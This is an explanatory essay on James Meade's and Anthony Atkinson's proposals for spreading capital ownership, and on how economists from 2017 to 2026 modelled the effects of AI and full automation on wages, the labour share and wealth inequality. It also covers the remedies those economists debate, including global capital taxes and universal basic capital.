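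At a 5 per cent return, an endowment of £10,000 yields £500 a year, far short of the substantial income from property that Meade had in mind. Atkinson defended the endowment as a start in life that could help young people pay for education, set up a business or buy a home. He also stressed that it would work alongside better returns for small savers. An 18-year-old who left £10,000 untouched until 65 would have about £16,000 in today's money at 1 per cent above inflation, but about £99,000 at 5 per cent above.

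Atkinson responded to the objection that redistribution reduces growth by arguing that standard models leave out ways that equality can help an economy. According to Finn, Atkinson concluded only that his programme might or might not reduce growth. Meade had been more worried about incentives, at least where redistribution relied on taxes alone.

Meade had also feared that able people would leave a country that limited large fortunes. Atkinson answered the modern version of this objection, that globalisation limits what governments can do. He pointed out that countries built early welfare states during the globalisation before 1914 and that governments themselves negotiate trade agreements. But he doubted whether a single country could effectively collect the annual wealth tax at the centre of Meade's programme, and asked only that the case for it be re-examined.

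Atkinson agreed with Meade that taxes alone could not reduce inequality enough. Finn reports Atkinson's estimate that returning British inequality to its 1960s level through income tax would require about 50 per cent more revenue from that tax. Atkinson's own costed programmes of taxes and transfers would have lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.04. Finn puts the British coefficient at about 0.25 in the 1970s and 0.36 in recent years, so this would reverse a little over a third of the rise. The calculation excludes the wealth fund, whose effect would depend on how much capital the state bought and on later profits.

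## 2017 to 2026: economists on AI and who receives capital income

In Atkinson's model, once robots cost no more than people, owners could receive the whole increase in output. From 2017, other economists worked out how much that result depends on what robots can do, who saves, and how long the economy takes to adjust. An essay at the end of 2025 revived Piketty's argument and applied it to a world in which AI can do nearly all the work. None of these writers cites Meade's 1964 book.

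### Three models from 2017 and 2018

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, assumed that machines can do exactly what people do. Output in their model is

F(K, H + M)

where K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour. An extra machine earns what it adds to output, but it also makes labour less scarce relative to capital. Wages fall, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses. If firms can keep building more of every kind of capital, wages may return to their old level in the long run, although the labour share still falls towards zero. If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, real wages fall and its owners take the gains.

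A government could tax those gains without slowing the economy, because a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz also mention giving workers shares in firms, since public money paid for much of the research behind AI. Atkinson had defended his public fund for the same reason, but Korinek and Stiglitz cite neither him nor Freeman. They cite Meade only for *Trade and Welfare* (1955), when discussing how removing one market failure can make matters worse while others remain.

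Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, close to Simon's. They assumed perfect competition, a constant interest rate and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). With one good and one type of worker, owners then receive only the going return on each unit of capital, so workers receive the gain from better technology. With many goods and many types of worker, the average wage still rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Some workers may lose, but all gain if they can move freely between occupations.

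Caselli and Manning listed several ways in which workers could still lose. Technology might weaken competition or raise interest rates, or output might come to depend on some scarce material rather than on labour. The labour share can also fall while the average wage rises, because owners may accumulate much more capital. They do not cite Meade, Freeman or Atkinson. They compare an economy before and after it has fully adjusted, so they leave out the years in between.

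Those years are the main concern of Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund. They assumed that robots are close substitutes for workers, that ordinary capital such as buildings is not, and that only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their basic model, better robots lower the wage at first if

σ₂ > σ₁/θ

Here σ₂ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and people, σ₁ is the elasticity between ordinary capital and the work that robots and people do, and θ is ordinary capital's share of costs. With their values of 0.5 for σ₁ and 0.35 for θ, the wage falls if σ₂ is above about 1.4. Calibrations to past American data put σ₂ between about 2 and 3.3, and they expected σ₂ to rise.

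The wage later recovers because high returns encourage owners to invest in ordinary capital, which increases the demand for labour. In one of the milder scenarios, where robots become three times as productive and σ₂ is 2.5, the wage stays below its starting level for 20 years and the labour share eventually falls from 61 to 44 per cent. In other scenarios the low-wage period lasts 50 years or more. Berg and colleagues agree with Caselli and Manning that the average worker may gain in the long run, but the gain could take a whole career to arrive. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, their pay falls by between 26 and 56 per cent and probably never recovers.

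Berg and colleagues quote Freeman's warning that workers without ownership stakes will become "serfs", but do not cite Meade or Atkinson. In their conclusion, they suggest taxing capital early, while returns are unusually high, to buy ownership shares for workers. They do not model this policy, and they suspect the tax would do more harm than usual because growth in their model comes from accumulating capital.

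### When capital no longer needs labour

On 29 December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a long essay about inequality under full automation. They argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. They do not name Meade, Freeman or Atkinson.

In their account, capital accumulation used to limit its own effect on inequality because capital needed labour. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. As owners accumulated machines, the return on each one fell and workers became more valuable. Suppose $100 of capital earns 5 per cent, or $5. If the stock doubles to $200 and the return falls to 2 per cent, owners as a group receive only $4. Most research fits this view. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found strong evidence that, at least in the United States,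 capital does not easily replace labour.

Machines that can do the work themselves remove the limit. If the return in this example falls only to 4.5 per cent when capital doubles, owners receive $9 instead of $5. If nothing stops this process, the capital share rises towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, even for very high wages, but wages would be a tiny part of total income.

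Under full automation, the distribution of income would follow the distribution of capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Their original wealth figure was 0.83, which they corrected in January 2026 because the report behind it had gone offline and was probably wrong. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75.

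But people own different kinds of assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making computers or robots. Company shares give their owners a better claim on the profits of automation, but they are very unequally owned, with a Gini coefficient probably well above 0.9. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares, and in 2023 the richest tenth of households owned 93 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households.

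The labour share has moved much less than these figures might suggest. According to Trammell and Patel, the capital share has recently reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming, but it is lower and steadier across the whole economy. Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist who also directs Google DeepMind's work on the economics of advanced AI, discussed the question with Trammell and Patel in June on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026). He cited a paper in which the American labour share has not fallen at all if the accounting methods are kept constant. He also saw almost no sign of AI in overall employment. Ownership is already concentrated, but the large shift of income from labour to capital is still only a forecast.

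### Why the gap could keep widening

In Meade's equation for the growth of fortunes, saving out of wages helps small fortunes catch up. Without wages, a fortune's growth depends only on the saving rate and the rate of return. Suppose two families without wages each own $100,000 and earn 10 per cent a year on it. If one saves half its income and the other saves four-fifths, their fortunes grow by 5 and 8 per cent a year. After 50 years the first family has about $1.1 million and the second about $4.7 million.

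Trammell and Patel expect the rich both to save more and to earn higher returns. They think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone had the same saving rate, return and tax rate. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Returns are unequal partly because many fast-growing companies are not listed on a stock exchange, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Much of a modern firm's value lies in its technology, which small investors find hard to judge and the firm may want to keep secret. Founders who start with little can still become richer than people who inherited fortunes. If AI systems eventually start the companies, the owners of those systems will also collect the income that founders now earn.

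This trend could reverse, since AI might make it easier to value firms or pool small savings. By June 2026 Trammell thought investing in the whole economy was "already not that hard", and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public soon.

Poor countries have a similar problem. Over the past 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Full automation would end that advantage. Natural resources would not replace it soon, since they bring in only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own many of them. In the June conversation, Trammell suggested that poor countries start buying into the AI supply chain now, either through sovereign wealth funds or by subsidising their citizens to buy shares.

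### A global tax and wider ownership

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global tax on capital, at rates that rise steeply with wealth. Meade had worried that able people would leave a country that taxed large fortunes, but here the greater danger is that the capital leaves. If one country raises its tax, an investor with equal amounts in two countries might put all new money in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent, the investor would have twice as much in the second country as in the first after about a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. Capital could also move more easily because robot factories would not need to stay near skilled workers.

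The tax would discourage saving, which would slow growth in an economy that grows by accumulating capital. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth. In a note added in January 2026, they say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid the slowdown. But ownership could keep concentrating under a consumption tax, and they want to spread economic power as well as income.

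For the same reason, their tax is not really an alternative to wider ownership. They want governments to redistribute capital itself, for example by taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment for every child. This is close to Atkinson's capital endowment and the tax that was to fund it. They argue that a tax on bequests should discourage saving less than a tax paid during people's lifetimes, citing research suggesting that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

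Distributing shares once would not be enough. Some people would save more than others and grow richer, while anyone who sold their shares and spent the money would have no wages with which to rebuild their savings. Trammell and Patel therefore consider requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth and limiting how fast the poorest can spend theirs. Freeman's observation that many workers quickly sell their company stock suggests that the second rule would matter, but it would also reduce the independence that Meade wanted property to provide.

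### How far the labour share could fall

In January 2026 the economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the conclusion depended on an extreme case. He accepted that AI could raise the capital share a great deal, but argued that the labour share would reach zero only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task or capital accumulated without limit.

Capital can accumulate without limit only if each new machine earns enough to cover its depreciation and the return savers want, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, every new machine, now and in the future, has to earn at least 33 per cent of its cost each year. If new machines earn less than that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of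 income at 70 or 80 per cent.

Such an economy would still be very unequal unless ownership changed. With a capital share of 70 per cent, Meade's formula and his 1959 figures give the top 5 per cent about 51 per cent of all personal income, compared with about 24 per cent at the labour share he used. Robots can also depress wages for a very long time without being perfect substitutes for workers. In one version of the model by Berg and colleagues, where robots compete for only some tasks and σ₂ is 20, the wage is still slightly below its starting level 283 years after robots become 20 per cent more productive.

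Albrecht also argued that a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, machines have to earn 10 per cent before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, and wages fall. A worldwide agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

This is a serious objection while most people live on wages. It weakens as the labour share falls, because people then lose little in wages and may gain more from the revenue. Albrecht does not weigh that revenue against the lost wages, and his reply does not mention Meade.

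### Work that people want from people

Imas has a different reason to doubt that the labour share must collapse. In what he calls the relational sector, customers care whether a person provides the service. Chicago Booth's *AI Makes Labor Cheap And Human Touch More Valuable* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the standard fear about AI and employment gets the structural economics backward".

Total spending on automated goods can fall even as people buy more of them. If people buy ten times as much but the price drops to a twentieth, they spend half as much as before and have more left for human services. If the price drops only to a fifth, they spend twice as much as before. Whether spending rises or falls depends on how quickly people have enough of what machines can make.

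Imas's argument extends beyond ballerinas to workers such as doctors. A machine might do most of a doctor's work, but the doctor keeps a job if patients will pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis. In an experiment that Imas described to Patel, people bid real money for an art print. When the print was the only copy, they offered much more if they believed a person had made it. When they heard that there were 500 copies, their bids fell sharply for the human print but did not change for the AI print. This suggests that buyers wanted a connection with the artist, but one experiment with prints is weak evidence of what people would pay for across a whole economy. Imas offered the high labour share as a scenario rather than a forecast, and complained that economists lack the data to judge it.

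Trammell expects human services to remain a small part of spending. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago who knows about horses, yogurt, tents and singers. The economist might predict that once machines made the other three plentiful, people would spend nearly all their money on singers. In fact, people invented many other things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed tiny.

Saving further weakens the relational case. People who never feel they have enough capital will save more and eventually own most of it. Their spending will then make up most of the total, and robots can build whatever they invest in. Imas replied that the very rich have usually spent their money or given it away, but he had no answer to the point that a few exceptions could decide the outcome if wealth were concentrated enough. Trammell added that such exceptions already exist, but have not taken over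 the economy because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

Even a thriving relational sector might not bring equality. Nobody in the conversation mentioned Meade, but the butlers and kitchen maids in his Brave New Capitalists' Paradise also sold human services, and he expected competition for those jobs to keep their pay low. Imas's scenario turns out better than Meade's only if demand for human company grows enough to raise wages.

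### Giving the public a stake

Imas was wary of relying on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because people without work would depend on whoever was in power. He preferred universal basic capital, under which everyone owns shares as private property. Meade had made much the same point about the independence of a man with capital. But shares take time to pay off, and Imas thought they would do little for someone who lost a job within the next six months.

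Trammell told Patel that under such a scheme the government could raise a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, use the money to buy shares in companies such as Anthropic at the market price, and distribute them to everybody. He preferred this to seizing part of one well-known company. Trammell and Patel also mention a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which the United States and other leading countries would merge their frontier AI projects into a few very large listed companies and regulate them like utilities. Investors would buy those shares with their own money, so people without savings would receive nothing.

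The size of the stake matters a great deal. The table starts from Trammell and Patel's figures for 2023. Its last two columns show the result if every group gave up the same proportion of its shares and the government divided those shares equally among all households.

| Households by wealth | Share of stock, 2023 | After sharing out a tenth | After sharing out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 49% | 27.5% |
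| Next 9% | 39% | 36% | 24% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 9% | 23% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 6% | 25.5% |

A stake of one tenth would raise the poorest half's holding about sixfold but leave the richest tenth of households with about 85 per cent. A stake of one half, Meade's later target for public ownership of national assets, would change the distribution far more. These figures also overstate how much Trammell's scheme would redistribute, because owners who sell at the market price keep the money and can buy other assets. The effect also depends on who pays the tax. Under a consumption tax, poorer households would pay for part of their own stake.

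The government would also have to choose which shares to buy. Patel pointed out that Anthropic could fail while an unknown robotics company took over the market, and Imas agreed that this was the main risk. Imas compared AI with electricity, whose users gained more than its suppliers, and with social media, where the platforms kept most of the profits. According to Trammell and Patel, the largest gains from a new technology have usually gone to someone other than its developers. Railways, for example, did more for the people who bought and sold goods than for railway owners. If AI follows that pattern, a fund that holds shares across the whole economy will give the public more than one that holds only AI companies.
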